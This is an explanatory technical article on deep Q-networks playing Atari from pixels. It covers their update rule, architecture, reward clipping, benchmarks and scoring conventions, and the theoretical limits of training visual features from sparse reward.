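# The limits of learning from reward alone in deep Q-networks that play Atari from pixels

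## How a deep Q-network learns from the screen and the score

A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that plays a video game by predicting how many points each available action will eventually bring. The program takes the action with the highest prediction, records the change in score, and adjusts the network. This is a form of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from a numerical reward, without examples of correct play. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained the first DQN on seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. A larger version was published in *Nature* in 2015, and its results made it the usual starting point for later work.

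The games run in the Arcade Learning Environment, an emulator that outputs the screen image and the score and accepts joystick moves. The network starts with random weights and no description of balls, ghosts or ladders. From changes in the score, it has to learn both how to turn images into useful features and which action to prefer based on those features. The method is attractive because it needs no other feedback, but each decision yields only one number, the change in score, and in many games that number is nearly always zero.

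### State, reward and action value

At each time step $t$, the agent (the program that plays) is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. In Atari, the action is one of at most 18 combinations of joystick and button, and the reward is the change in the game score. The state should contain everything relevant to what happens next. A single screen is not enough because a still image of Pong, for example, shows the ball's position but not its direction. Mnih and colleagues therefore define the state as the whole sequence of screens and actions so far, though in practice they use only the last four images.

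The agent's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

Here $T$ is the step on which the game ends and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, normally 0.99. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value, and one 1,000 steps away, roughly a minute of play, keeps about 0.004%. Researchers grade agents on the undiscounted score, which differs slightly from the training objective. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that agents still generally score better when they train on the discounted sum.

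The "Q" in the name stands for the action value. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the largest expected return that any way of playing can achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$. An agent that knew $Q^*$ would need no further plan, since it could pick the action with the highest value every time. The values also obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

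In words, the value of an action equals the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. Classical Q-learning keeps a table with one entry per state and action, and moves each entry slightly towards the right-hand side of the equation. Atari games have too many possible states for a table, because the console's 1,024 bits of memory allow up to $2^{1024}$ of them. A DQN replaces the table with a network $Q(s,a;\theta)$, where $\theta$ are its weights, and relies on the network to give similar values to similar screens.

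### One update, step by step

Training alternates between playing and correcting.

1. The agent runs the current images through the network and gets one value per action. With probability $\epsilon$ it ignores them and acts at random; otherwise it takes the highest. Researchers call this rule epsilon-greedy exploration. Mnih and colleagues lowered $\epsilon$ from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then held it there.
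2. It stores the transition, meaning the state, action, reward and next state, in a replay memory that holds the latest million.
3. After every fourth step it draws 32 stored transitions at random.
4. For each of them it computes a target with an older copy of the network, the target network, whose weights are $\theta^-$:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

If the game ended on that transition, the target is just $r$.

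5. It changes $\theta$ slightly so as to reduce the loss, the average squared gap between target and prediction:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(y - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\right]$$

Suppose a stored transition has a reward of 1, and the target network's highest value for the next state is 5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. If the network currently predicts 5.50 for the action taken, the error is 0.45, and the update moves the prediction up. The other 17 outputs have no target on this transition, so their values change only because they share weights with the output being corrected. The convolutional layers learn only from errors like this one, which travel back from a single output through the dense layers.

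The update treats the target $y$ as a fixed label, although it came from a copy of the same network. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls this a semi-gradient step and warns that letting gradients flow through the target changes the algorithm. Bista also says the 2015 version refined the algorithm by clipping the error so that one very wrong prediction cannot produce an enormous update.

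Only one term of the target, the reward $r$, comes from the game, and the rest is the network's own estimate of future reward. Where reward is sparse, $r$ is zero on almost every step, so most of training fits the network to 0.99 times an older estimate. These estimates become informative only as information about real rewards spreads backwards from the states just before a reward to earlier ones.

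Deep Q-networks use replay memory and a target network because this arrangement is fragile. Successive frames look almost alike, and a network that trained on them in order would fit whatever the agent was doing at the time. Random draws from the memory mix old and new play. They also let the network reuse transitions. With 32 draws every four steps, an average transition enters about eight updates. When DeepMind's researchers switched replay off, performance deteriorated severely, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*.

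If one set of weights produced both the prediction and the target, every correction to the prediction would also shift the target. A deep Q-network therefore computes the target with a target network, a copy of the weights that stays frozen between updates. The DQN in *State-Aware Variational Thompson Sampling for Deep Q-Networks* (2021), which follows the standard design, refreshes this copy every 10,000 transitions.

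Neither device guarantees stable learning. Value estimates can diverge when a method combines an approximate value function, targets built from its own estimates, and data from a different policy than the one it is learning about. A DQN combines all three. Bista cites Baird's counterexample, a small textbook case in which even a linear approximator diverges under these conditions. When a DQN learns badly, unstable value learning is therefore a possible cause, as is the limited information in the reward.

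### The network and where its weights are

The emulator produces colour images of 210 × 160 pixels. Preprocessing takes the brighter value at each pixel from two successive frames, because some games draw objects only on every other frame. It then converts the result to grey and shrinks it to 84 × 84. The network's input is a stack of four such images, which covers roughly a quarter of a second, long enough to show which way a ball is moving.

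The network starts with three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image and so apply the same few weights at every position on the screen. These layers form the encoder, and their outputs are called the representation, or features. The features go to a dense layer of 512 units, each connected to every feature. The output layer then has one unit per action, so a single pass through the network gives the values of all actions. Each layer except the last ends in a rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

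*Rainbow* (2017), an agent that combines several improvements to DQN, lists the filter sizes and strides it inherited, a stride being the number of pixels a filter moves at a time. They are enough to work out the size of the network for a game with all 18 actions:

| Layer | Filters or units | Output | Parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 32 filters, 8 × 8, stride 4 | 20 × 20 × 32 | 8,224 | 0.5% |
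| Convolution 2 | 64 filters, 4 × 4, stride 2 | 9 × 9 × 64 | 32,832 | 1.9% |
| Convolution 3 | 64 filters, 3 × 3, stride 1 | 7 × 7 × 64 | 36,928 | 2.2% |
| Dense | 512 units | 512 | 1,606,144 | 94.8% |
| Output | 18 units | 18 | 9,234 | 0.5% |
| Total | | | 1,693,362 | |

The last convolutional layer produces 7 × 7 × 64 = 3,136 numbers, and connecting each of them to 512 units takes 1.6 million weights. The convolutional encoder, which processes the image, has about 78,000 parameters, less than 5% of the total. The 2013 network was smaller, with two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters and a dense layer of 256 units. It had about 0.68 million parameters for 18 actions, and most of them were also in the connection between the encoder and the dense layer. This large connection later caused problems when researchers tried to make the network larger.

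### Reward clipping

A DQN learns from a simplified version of the score on the screen. During training, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with +1 and every negative reward with −1, and left zeros unchanged. They wanted one learning rate to work for all games, even though scoring scales differ enormously. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) compares Pong, where each point is worth 1, with Ms. Pac-Man, where eating one ghost can be worth 1,600. It also shows that, with an ordinary squared loss, doubling the size of the targets quadruples the updates to the lower layers, which make up the encoder.

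Clipping discards the size of every reward, so a ghost worth 1,600 points counts as much as a single dot, and the agent maximises how often it scores instead of how much. Van Hasselt and colleagues observe that this sometimes leads to qualitatively different play. In most games it does little harm. The likely reason, given in *Return-based Scaling* (2021), is that collecting many rewards regardless of size happens to suit the design of many Atari games.

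After clipping, each reward is −1, 0 or 1, so the game supplies at most about 1.6 bits per decision to a network that takes in more than 28,000 pixel values at a time. Because researchers grade the agent on the real score, a disappointing result in a game like Ms. Pac-Man may come partly from the clipping and does not necessarily mean that the network has learned poor features.

### Frames, steps and hours of play

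Papers measure experience in frames or agent steps. A frame is one image from the emulator, which runs at 60 frames a second. An agent step is one decision. The agent normally repeats each action for four frames, so confusing the two units produces a fourfold error.

The standard training run for a DQN has long been 200 million frames, or 50 million agent steps, because the agent usually repeats each action for four frames. At 60 frames a second, that is about 38.6 days of continuous play. *Dopamine* (2018), a widely used software framework, divides the same total into 200 rounds of 250,000 agent steps. Machado and colleagues repeated each action for five frames in their DQN runs, so their 200 million frames contain only 40 million decisions.

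The short budget comes from *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019), which allowed its agent 102,400 steps, equal to 409,600 frames or 114 minutes of play. Later work rounded this to 100,000 steps and named the test Atari 100k. *Uncovering RL Integration in SSL Loss* (2024) compares this with about 39 days for the conventional benchmark, a ratio of 1 to 500. Atari 100k uses 26 games, which the 2019 paper picked because existing agents could learn them. It leaves out games in which an ordinary agent makes no progress, so good results on it don't show how well an agent would do on those.

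DQN usually makes one update per four agent steps (a replay ratio of 0.25), so the long budget allows about 12.5 million updates and the short one allows 25,000. A DQN with its original settings therefore gets too few updates on Atari 100k as well as too little play. For this reason, agents designed for the short budget often use a higher replay ratio.

### Comparing scores across games

Raw points mean nothing across games, so researchers rescale them:

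$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

In a hypothetical game, random play averages 200 points, the human reference 4,200 and the agent 1,200. The agent's normalised score is (1,200 − 200) / (4,200 − 200) = 0.25, or 25%. By definition, random play scores 0 and the human reference scores 1, while an agent worse than random scores below 0.

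Sources differ on how skilled the human in the formula is. Google Research describes a professional games tester, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) calls its version of the measure "Expert HNS" for that reason. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) describes a score of 1 as average human performance. Either way, 1 marks a reference level of play rather than the highest score the game allows, and agents far exceed it in some games.

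Very high scores on a few games distort the mean. On Atari 100k, Breakout, Boxing and Krull are easy enough for agents that these games alone can inflate it. In the 200-million-frame setting, some agents reach normalised scores above 50 in James Bond. The median has the opposite fault, since an agent could score zero on nearly half the games without changing it. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommended the interquartile mean (IQM) in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, and most later papers report it. With ten training runs on each of 26 games, there are 260 scores. The IQM drops the lowest 65 and the highest 65 and averages the remaining 130.

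The IQM can miss progress in learning from reward because it discards the bottom quarter of results, where the games in which an agent never learns to score tend to fall. An improvement confined to those games may not change the IQM at all, and only game-by-game tables will show it.

Small differences between the scores in different papers deserve little weight. Agarwal and colleagues trained each of five agents 100 times on Atari 100k and found that published medians, usually from three to five runs, could be well above or below the true value. Reporting the best evaluation during training, instead of the result at the end, also changed Atari 100k scores by more than the real differences between the agents.

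An agent can score well by memorising a sequence of moves, because the emulator is deterministic. Each game begins in the same state, and the same moves always produce the same outcome. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with the Brute, a program that records the sequences it has tried and repeats the best one. To prevent this, they used a convention called sticky actions. On every frame, with probability 0.25, the emulator repeats the previous action instead of the new one. The delay is short (the chance of missing all four frames of a step is 1 in 256), but it breaks memorised sequences. In Asterix, the Brute's score fell from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. The older safeguard, a random number of idle moves at the start of a game, leaves everything after the start deterministic, and the Brute still does well under it. Results with and without sticky actions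 are not strictly comparable.

### Speed, ceiling and size

The complaint that reward alone is a poor training signal can mean three things. The first is that learning is slow, as measured by sample complexity, the amount of play an agent needs to reach a given score. Atari 100k tests little else. The second is that the agent stops improving well below the score the game allows, however long it plays. Runs of 200 million frames can help show whether this happens, but two-hour runs are generally too short. The third is that, with the same play and reward, enlarging the network with more filters, units or layers doesn't improve the score and may lower it.

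These problems can occur separately and can have different causes. An agent may learn slowly and still finish far above the human reference, or learn quickly and then stall. An agent that never finds a reward will have a low final score even if its encoder is excellent, and a large network may fail because of how its layers connect. A training signal that doubles an agent's score at two hours of play may not change its score at 38 days.

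## Why features and policy came to be trained together

Before 2013, most programs that learned to act from images used features that a person had designed or a separate training stage had produced. Reinforcement learning only set the weight of each feature. One reason for this split was that the success of TD-Gammon, a 1990s neural network that learned superhuman backgammon by playing against itself, had proved hard to repeat in chess, Go and checkers. Many concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice rolls provide some of the exploration. After theorists showed that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge, most of the field turned to linear methods with better convergence guarantees, as Mnih and colleagues recount. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that neural networks had a reputation for being too slow and inaccurate for games, and that the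 master's theses of many "stubborn students" had confirmed it.

### Features designed by hand

A linear learner estimates the value of an action by adding up the weights of the features present on the screen. It cannot build new features out of old ones, so the designer has to supply every feature that matters. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, tested five such feature sets on 55 games using Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that estimates the value of the agent's actual way of playing.

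The simplest list, Basic, divides the screen into 16 × 14 tiles and records which of 128 colours appear in each, giving 28,672 yes-or-no features. BASS cuts the colours to eight and adds every pair of features, about 1.6 million in all. Pairs let the learner give weight to a green object near a red one, which in Asterix means the player is close to something worth collecting. DISCO detects objects, sorts them into classes and records their positions and velocities. LSH gives similar codes to screens that look alike. The fifth list, RAM, uses the console's 1,024 bits of memory instead of the screen.

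Learning agents beat simple baselines, such as random play or repeating one action, in 40 of the 55 games. BASS generally did best. Of the five feature sets, DISCO is the closest to how a person would describe a game, but it did worst. BASS was significantly better than DISCO on 48 games and significantly worse on five. DISCO had worked reasonably well on the five games that the researchers used for tuning, but it failed on unfamiliar ones. RAM did worse than BASS on 29 games and better on only 20, even though the memory holds the complete state of the game, because a linear learner needs that information in a form it can use.

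These lists also took work for each new game. Basic, BASS and DISCO subtract the game's background from the screen. The researchers computed each background in advance from thousands of screens, which they collected by replaying part of a recorded human game and then acting at random. The method assumes that the background stays still, which is false in games that scroll.

In *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games*, Bellemare, Veness and Bowling (2012) added a component that learned to predict which parts of the screen the joystick affects. It learned from one human game of at least two minutes per title, and the program used its predictions to track the player's character. The program then recorded the Basic features separately for each of 100 possible character positions, for a total of 2.9 million features. The addition helped significantly in 17 of 46 test games and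 hurt in seven. It rarely helped in side-scrolling games, where the joystick moves most of the picture.

However, hand-designed features could make learning very fast. The same paper describes an earlier system by Diuk, Cohen and Littman that received a restricted version of Pitfall! as a set of objects and logical relations. It found the best possible behaviour within a single episode, but it needed an object detector written for that one game.

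### An autoencoder first, a policy second

Another approach was to learn features without supervision instead of designing them by hand. In *Deep Learning of Visual Control Policies*, Lange and Riedmiller (2010) first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image through a narrow layer and then tries to reconstruct it. The values in the narrow layer served as features. In the second stage, a reinforcement learner used those features in place of the image. The method learned successful policies from both synthetic and real images, with no predefined image processing.

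Abtahi and Fasel, in *Deep Belief Nets as Function Approximators for Reinforcement Learning*, also started with an unsupervised stage, but then trained the network on values, a step they compare to fine-tuning a classifier. Reward can still correct the features in this kind of design, which it cannot do when an autoencoder stays fixed after its first stage.

The fixed version is weak because its autoencoder learns to reproduce the screen, whether or not the details matter for play. A typical reconstruction loss counts every pixel equally. The ball in Breakout covers only a handful of the screen's 33,600 pixels, so an autoencoder can omit it with almost no increase in loss, even though a player needs to see it to avoid losing. A large animated background, by contrast, takes up room in the narrow layer even when it is irrelevant to play. The usual second stage, neural fitted Q-iteration, also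 had a practical drawback. Each update runs through the entire data set, so the computation per update grows with experience, whereas a DQN update always uses 32 transitions.

### The argument for a single loss

Riedmiller also co-wrote the 2013 DQN paper, which dropped the separate first stage. Mnih and colleagues argued partly by analogy with image and speech recognition, where networks trained directly on raw input had overtaken systems with handcrafted features. They saw no reason why control should be different. They also suggested that an end-to-end network "may learn features that are directly relevant to discriminating action-values".

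Training the encoder on reward teaches it to represent the differences between screens that affect reward, provided that the agent receives enough of it. A reconstruction loss does not select for those differences. Suppose two Breakout screens differ only in where the ball is, and one leads to a point while the other leads to a lost life. Their training targets will come to differ, and the network can reduce its error only if the encoder distinguishes the two screens. If the screens differ only in decoration, their targets agree, and representing the difference does not reduce the loss.

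Mnih and colleagues saw that this condition was a problem. They described reward as "frequently sparse, noisy and delayed", and noted that it can arrive thousands of steps after an action, whereas in supervised learning every input comes with its answer. They had no theoretical solution, and based their case on showing that the method worked.

Their other argument was generality. In 2013 the team used the same network design, algorithm and settings for all seven games, except that in Space Invaders the agent repeated each action for three frames instead of four, because at four the blinking lasers became invisible. For the 2015 version the team chose the settings by an informal search on five games and then kept them for all 49. The linear learners had also used fixed settings tuned on five games, so the advance was not having to prepare a background model or human recordings for each game.

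The design still included some prior knowledge. The convolutional layers were designed for images, and the 2015 agent also received the number of lives left. During training, losing a life counted as the end of an episode, so the target for that transition contained no future reward. In games with a life counter, the agent therefore learned from both the score and a marker for each death, which is slightly more than reward alone.

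### The scores in 2013 and 2015

The 2013 paper compares average scores on seven games. "Hand-designed" means the best of the linear learners' feature lists for each game, and "contingency" means the method that tracks the player's character.

| Game | Random | Hand-designed | Contingency | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 996 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 5.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
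| Enduro | 0 | 129 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −19 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 614 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 665 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 268 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat both linear methods on every game, even though it saw only grey images and the linear methods received separate colour channels. In many Atari games, these channels are nearly a map of each type of object. The only program to beat DQN was HyperNEAT, on Space Invaders. HyperNEAT evolves networks instead of training them on errors. Using a hand-engineered object detector, it scored 1,720 points in its best game, against 1,075 in DQN's best.

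DQN's score, normalised against a human expert's, is about 560% in Breakout but only 6% in Seaquest and 10% in Q*bert. Mnih and colleagues attributed the low scores to the need for strategies that extend over long periods.

Two years later, the larger network outperformed the best earlier learners on 43 of 49 games and reached at least 75% of the professional tester's score on 29. Google Research described it as the first general-purpose agent trained end-to-end on a wide variety of challenging tasks. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, and the ball then bounced behind the bricks and cleared them without further help.

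The team also looked for signs that the network had learned sensible features. In Pong, when the ball was far away, the network predicted a value of about 0.7 for every action. When the ball came close and only an upward move could reach it, the predicted value of "down" fell to −0.9 while "up" stayed high. In Space Invaders, the team mapped the activity of the last hidden layer for screens from human play and from the agent's play, and found similar structure in both. The features seem to have carried over to situations the agent had not produced itself, although the evidence for this is a single map from one game.

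Some of DQN's lead over earlier learners in 2015 came from the weakness of those learners. DQN trained on about 38 days of play per game, while the linear learners in the Arcade Learning Environment paper trained on at most 17 days (5,000 episodes of up to five minutes each). Their features were also far from the best that a person could design. A later hand-designed set called Blob-PROST, modelled on the biases of DQN's own network, made a linear learner competitive with DQN.

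### What the component tests isolated

In 2015 the team also tested versions of DQN with parts removed or replaced on five games, training each version for a fifth of the usual time and reporting its best evaluation. One version replaced the convolutional network with a single linear layer but kept replay and the target network.

| Game | Full DQN | No target network | No replay | Neither | Linear network |
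|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 316.8 | 240.7 | 10.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Enduro | 1,006 | 831 | 142 | 29 | 62 |
| River Raid | 7,447 | 4,103 | 2,868 | 1,453 | 2,347 |
| Seaquest | 2,894 | 823 | 1,003 | 276 | 657 |
| Space Invaders | 1,089 | 826 | 373 | 302 | 301 |

Replacing the convolutional network with a linear layer cut the score by at least two thirds in every game and almost eliminated it in Breakout. Replay and a target network are clearly not enough without a network that can build features. But removing replay did almost as much harm, even though the convolutional encoder was intact and the reward was the same. Without replay, DQN scored 10 in Breakout instead of 317 because it failed to make stable use of the reward information, not because it had too little. Low scores elsewhere could have the same cause.

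The most direct test of the choice of training signal would keep the convolutional encoder and change how its weights are set, for instance by training it to predict the next screen or by leaving its weights random. Neither DQN paper includes this test. The comparison with a linear layer removes the encoder altogether, so it shows that learned features matter but not whether reward is the best way to learn them.

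The 2015 results show that reward can be enough to train both a useful encoder and a good policy from random weights. The agent learned both on dozens of games from the score and the death marker, which many researchers had doubted was possible. But it had far more practice than the professional tester, with 38 days on each game compared to about two hours. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training signal because, as Google Research points out, a person new to Breakout already knows how a ball bounces off a wall.

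### Why the recipe lasted

End-to-end training is convenient because it minimises a single loss. Researchers don't have to balance two objectives, decide when a first stage has trained long enough, or collect images for that stage before the agent can play well enough to reach the later parts of a game. To train an agent on a new game, they run the same program again.

Later agents mostly improved parts of the system other than the encoder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) kept the replay memory and target network but changed the target calculation so that the current network picks the next action and the older copy supplies its value, which reduces overestimation. Rainbow combined six such extensions on top of the same convolutional layers. Keeping the encoder's design fixed made it easy to credit a gain to the change under study, and probably also meant that few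 people questioned how the encoder learned.

In *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2021) described joint training of features and policy as "standard practice" since the 2015 DQN, with applications from robots to driving simulators. They found its simplicity appealing but objected that relying on reward to learn visual features "can be severely limiting". When reward is sparse, an agent may have to reach a goal many times by luck before its encoder learns to recognise the goal. Features learned from reward may also be of little use outside the task they were learned on. The 2015 experiments could not reveal this second problem because the team trained a new network for each of the 49 games.

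The few direct tests of training the encoder without reward had also favoured end-to-end training. Stooke and colleagues cite two papers from 2020 in which agents scored lower once reward no longer trained the encoder. These were side experiments in work on other methods, and the researchers had little reason to tune the replacement objective to train the encoder by itself. Stooke and colleagues designed an objective for that purpose, and it matched or beat end-to-end training in most of their environments.

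## What theory says reward can teach an encoder

Stooke and colleagues' objection to learning visual features from reward has a theoretical counterpart, a count of the bits of information in the score. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, argued in *Predictive Learning*, a talk at the 2016 NeurIPS conference, that machines need to learn predictive models of the world from raw data. In *A Path to AI*, slides from the following month, LeCun (2017) estimated that pure reinforcement learning supplies "a few bits for some samples". He estimated that human labels supply 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, and that predicting missing parts of the input, such as the next frames of a video, supplies millions. LeCun (2019) repeated the figures for reward and labels.

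LeCun holds that the number of samples needed to train a large network depends on how much information it has to predict. He adds that a network can be larger if it has to predict more, and that predicting a value function is not enough. If he is right, having too little to predict would explain both slow learning and the poor use of large networks.

### Counting the bits in the score

Clipped rewards make the count easy for a DQN. Suppose a reward of +1 arrives on one step in 100, independently of everything else, and all other rewards are zero. The most information that one reward can carry is its entropy:

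$$-0.01\log_2 0.01 - 0.99\log_2 0.99 \approx 0.081 \text{ bits}$$

Over the standard 50 million steps, this comes to about 4 million bits, and over the 100,000 steps of Atari 100k, about 8,100 bits. The network has 1.69 million parameters, so it receives at most 2.4 bits per parameter in the longer run and one bit per 210 parameters in the shorter one. If the agent scores only once in 10,000 steps, the shorter run supplies about 150 bits in total. Each new 84 × 84 screen takes 56,448 bits to store, but most of those bits are predictable from the previous screen or irrelevant to play, and LeCun's slides call the bits from predicting the input "unreliable".

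The comparison with the parameter count is weaker evidence than it seems, because many settings of the weights produce the same play and an agent doesn't need to determine every parameter. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a standard identity to show that the information an agent gains about a target, over all its episodes, cannot exceed the target's initial entropy. That entropy may be small if the target is a good policy, such as one for Pong, which consists mostly of moving the paddle towards the ball.

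A theorem in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) states that an optimal deterministic policy contains $n \log m$ bits about its environment, where $n$ is the number of states and $m$ the number of actions. With 18 actions, that is 4.2 bits per state, which seems to imply that 8,100 bits would determine the best action in only about 1,900 states. But a policy can contain that much information only if the best action in one state doesn't help predict the best action in another. Atari games are far more regular, so the same number of bits could cover more states. Shifting the ball by one pixel rarely changes the best action, and convolutional layers have some of this regularity built in.

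The count also covers only part of what trains the encoder. The training target, called a temporal-difference target, depends on the next screen as well as the reward, so it can contain information about which screens lead to which even when $r$ is zero. Replaying a stored reward eight times adds no new information about the reward, but the network can extract more of the information already there. The 8,100 bits therefore limit what the agent can learn from the rewards themselves, but the encoder may learn more than that about the game.

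The number of bits per step also depends on how the agent plays. The tutorial *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) ties data efficiency to what information an agent seeks, how it seeks it and what it retains. Epsilon-greedy exploration does not seek information. The same puzzle arises in Atari and in language models, where *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) observes that reinforcement learning keeps succeeding even though counting bits this way suggests it should be extremely inefficient.

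In *Loss is its own Reward*, Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016) call reward a "difficult and impoverished signal for end-to-end optimization" because it is often delayed and sparse. They argue that a self-supervised loss gives the encoder a gradient on every transition, whether or not the agent scored. A DQN also computes a gradient on every transition, so the strength of their argument depends on what that gradient does when there is no reward.

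### What happens when every reward is zero

Consider an agent that has not yet scored. With $r = 0$ everywhere, the Bellman equation becomes

$$Q(s,a) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

When every reward is zero and the discount factor is 0.99, $Q = 0$ for every state and action satisfies the Bellman equation. It is the only bounded solution, because the equation requires the largest absolute value of $Q$ to be at most 0.99 times itself, which is possible only if that value is zero. A network can therefore satisfy the equation by outputting zero for every screen, and its encoder doesn't need to tell any two screens apart.

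The features also stop changing as the network approaches this solution. Write the predicted value of one action as $Q = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is the list of 512 numbers that enter the output layer and $w$ is that action's weights. If the same action is also best in the next state, the error is

$$\delta = \gamma\, w\cdot\phi(s') - w\cdot\phi(s)$$

and gradient descent changes the two factors in proportion to

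$$\Delta \phi(s) \propto \delta\, w, \qquad \Delta w \propto \delta\, \phi(s)$$

With no reward, $\delta$ is proportional to the output weights $w$, so the gradient on the features $\phi$ is proportional to the square of $w$. If the output weights shrink to a tenth of their size, this gradient shrinks to a hundredth. When a different action is best in the next state, $\delta$ also depends on that action's weights, but the scaling is the same if all the output weights shrink together. The gradient on the convolutional layers, which lie below $\phi$, also passes through $w$. The network can therefore remove its error by shrinking the output weights while barely changing the features.

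This does not stop learning permanently. When the first reward arrives, $\delta$ is close to 1. The output weights then change in proportion to $\phi$, which may still be large, and the features start to change once $w$ has grown. Recovery is harder if the features have degenerated, and researchers have since measured this loss of capacity in trained networks. DQN's optimiser, RMSProp, offsets some of the shrinkage by dividing each gradient by its recent average size, but this also amplifies noise.

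Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, derive the general form of these equations. They write $\Phi$ for a table with one row of features per state, $P$ for the probabilities of moving between states under a fixed policy, and $R$ for the expected rewards:

$$\partial_t \Phi = \alpha\,(R + \gamma P \Phi w - \Phi w)\,w^\top$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate of the features. Lyle and Rowland conclude that, under sparse reward, an agent may learn to predict nearly zero by setting $w$ close to zero, which effectively stops the features from changing further.

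They also show that temporal-difference learning picks up some information with no reward at all. Suppose the agent stores a table of values $V$, with no separate features, and starts from random numbers $V_0$. With zero reward, the values decay as

$$V_t = e^{-t(I-\gamma P)}\,V_0$$

This formula splits the random starting values into patterns, the eigenvectors of $P$, which fade at different rates. A pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ fades at rate $1 - \gamma\lambda$. Patterns with $\lambda$ near 1 change little from one step to the next. An example is a pattern with one value throughout one room of a maze and another in the next room. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a pattern with $\lambda = 0.5$ fades about 25 times as fast as one with $\lambda = 0.99$, so before the values vanish, they come to reflect which states are close together in play. An agent trained on complete returns would shrink every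 pattern at the same rate and learn nothing about transitions in this way.

With only one value function, this benefit is small. The slowest pattern, which survives longest, has $\lambda = 1$ and assigns the same value to every state, so it cannot distinguish between states. Several value functions with different random starts retain several patterns between them, so Lyle and Rowland studied a network with many outputs that share one set of features. If all the outputs predict the same zero reward, the features line up with the slow patterns but still shrink towards zero. If each output predicts the return from a different, randomly generated reward, the features do not collapse. These rewards, called random cumulants, contain no information about the score, but in the theory they prevent collapse because the correct prediction is no longer zero.

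The theorems assume a finite set of states, a fixed policy, distinct real eigenvalues, fixed output weights and a number of outputs that tends to infinity. They also let the features of each state move independently and update all states at once. Atari games have finitely many states, but a DQN changes its policy throughout training, updates its output weights, learns from 32 transitions at a time and shares weights between screens. Fixing the output weights matters because when Lyle and Rowland let them vary in a small four-room maze, one feature first resembled a slow, smooth pattern and later a jagged one, which the theorem does not predict.

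Lyle and Rowland also tested the idea on Atari by adding predictions of random cumulants to a Double DQN. The agent did well in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must make a long series of exact moves before scoring, and in a version of Pong that hid the negative rewards. No agent learned when they hid rewards in the other three games, so they could not extend the test beyond Pong. Random cumulants also raised scores in games with frequent rewards, which they had not expected, though learning was unstable in Seaquest. The results on the two sparse tasks fit the collapse theory, but the gains in games with frequent rewards suggest that the extra predictions also help for some other reason.

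### One value function constrains the features weakly

Once the agent receives rewards, the zero solution no longer fits, but a network can still predict values with very poor features. *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) points out a trivial solution for a single policy, in which the representation is one number, the value itself, so that $\phi(s) = V(s)$ and $w = 1$. This predicts the value perfectly, but it gives any two states with the same value the same representation, however different those states are.

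A DQN predicts a value for each action, so the equivalent trivial representation has up to 18 numbers. At any one moment, the action values require at most 18 of the 512 independent directions in the last hidden layer, and the loss does not constrain the rest. The constraint is stronger over a training run. Lyle and Rowland note that an agent has to express a sequence of value functions as its estimates improve, and features that fit only the current one may be useless for the next.

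Bellemare and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which a good representation must allow a linear output layer to approximate the value function of every possible policy. They measure a representation by its worst error:

$$L(\phi) = \max_{\pi}\, \lVert \hat V^{\pi}_{\phi} - V^{\pi} \rVert^2$$

where $\hat V^{\pi}_{\phi}$ is the best linear approximation to $V^\pi$ from the features $\phi$. They prove that it is enough to check a special subset, which they call adversarial value functions. For $n$ states there are at most $2^n$ of these, and finding even one is NP-hard, so the exact problem is impractical. They then replace the worst case with the average error over some chosen collection of value functions. The best $d$ features for that problem are the collection's first $d$ principal components, the patterns that account for most of the variation in it.

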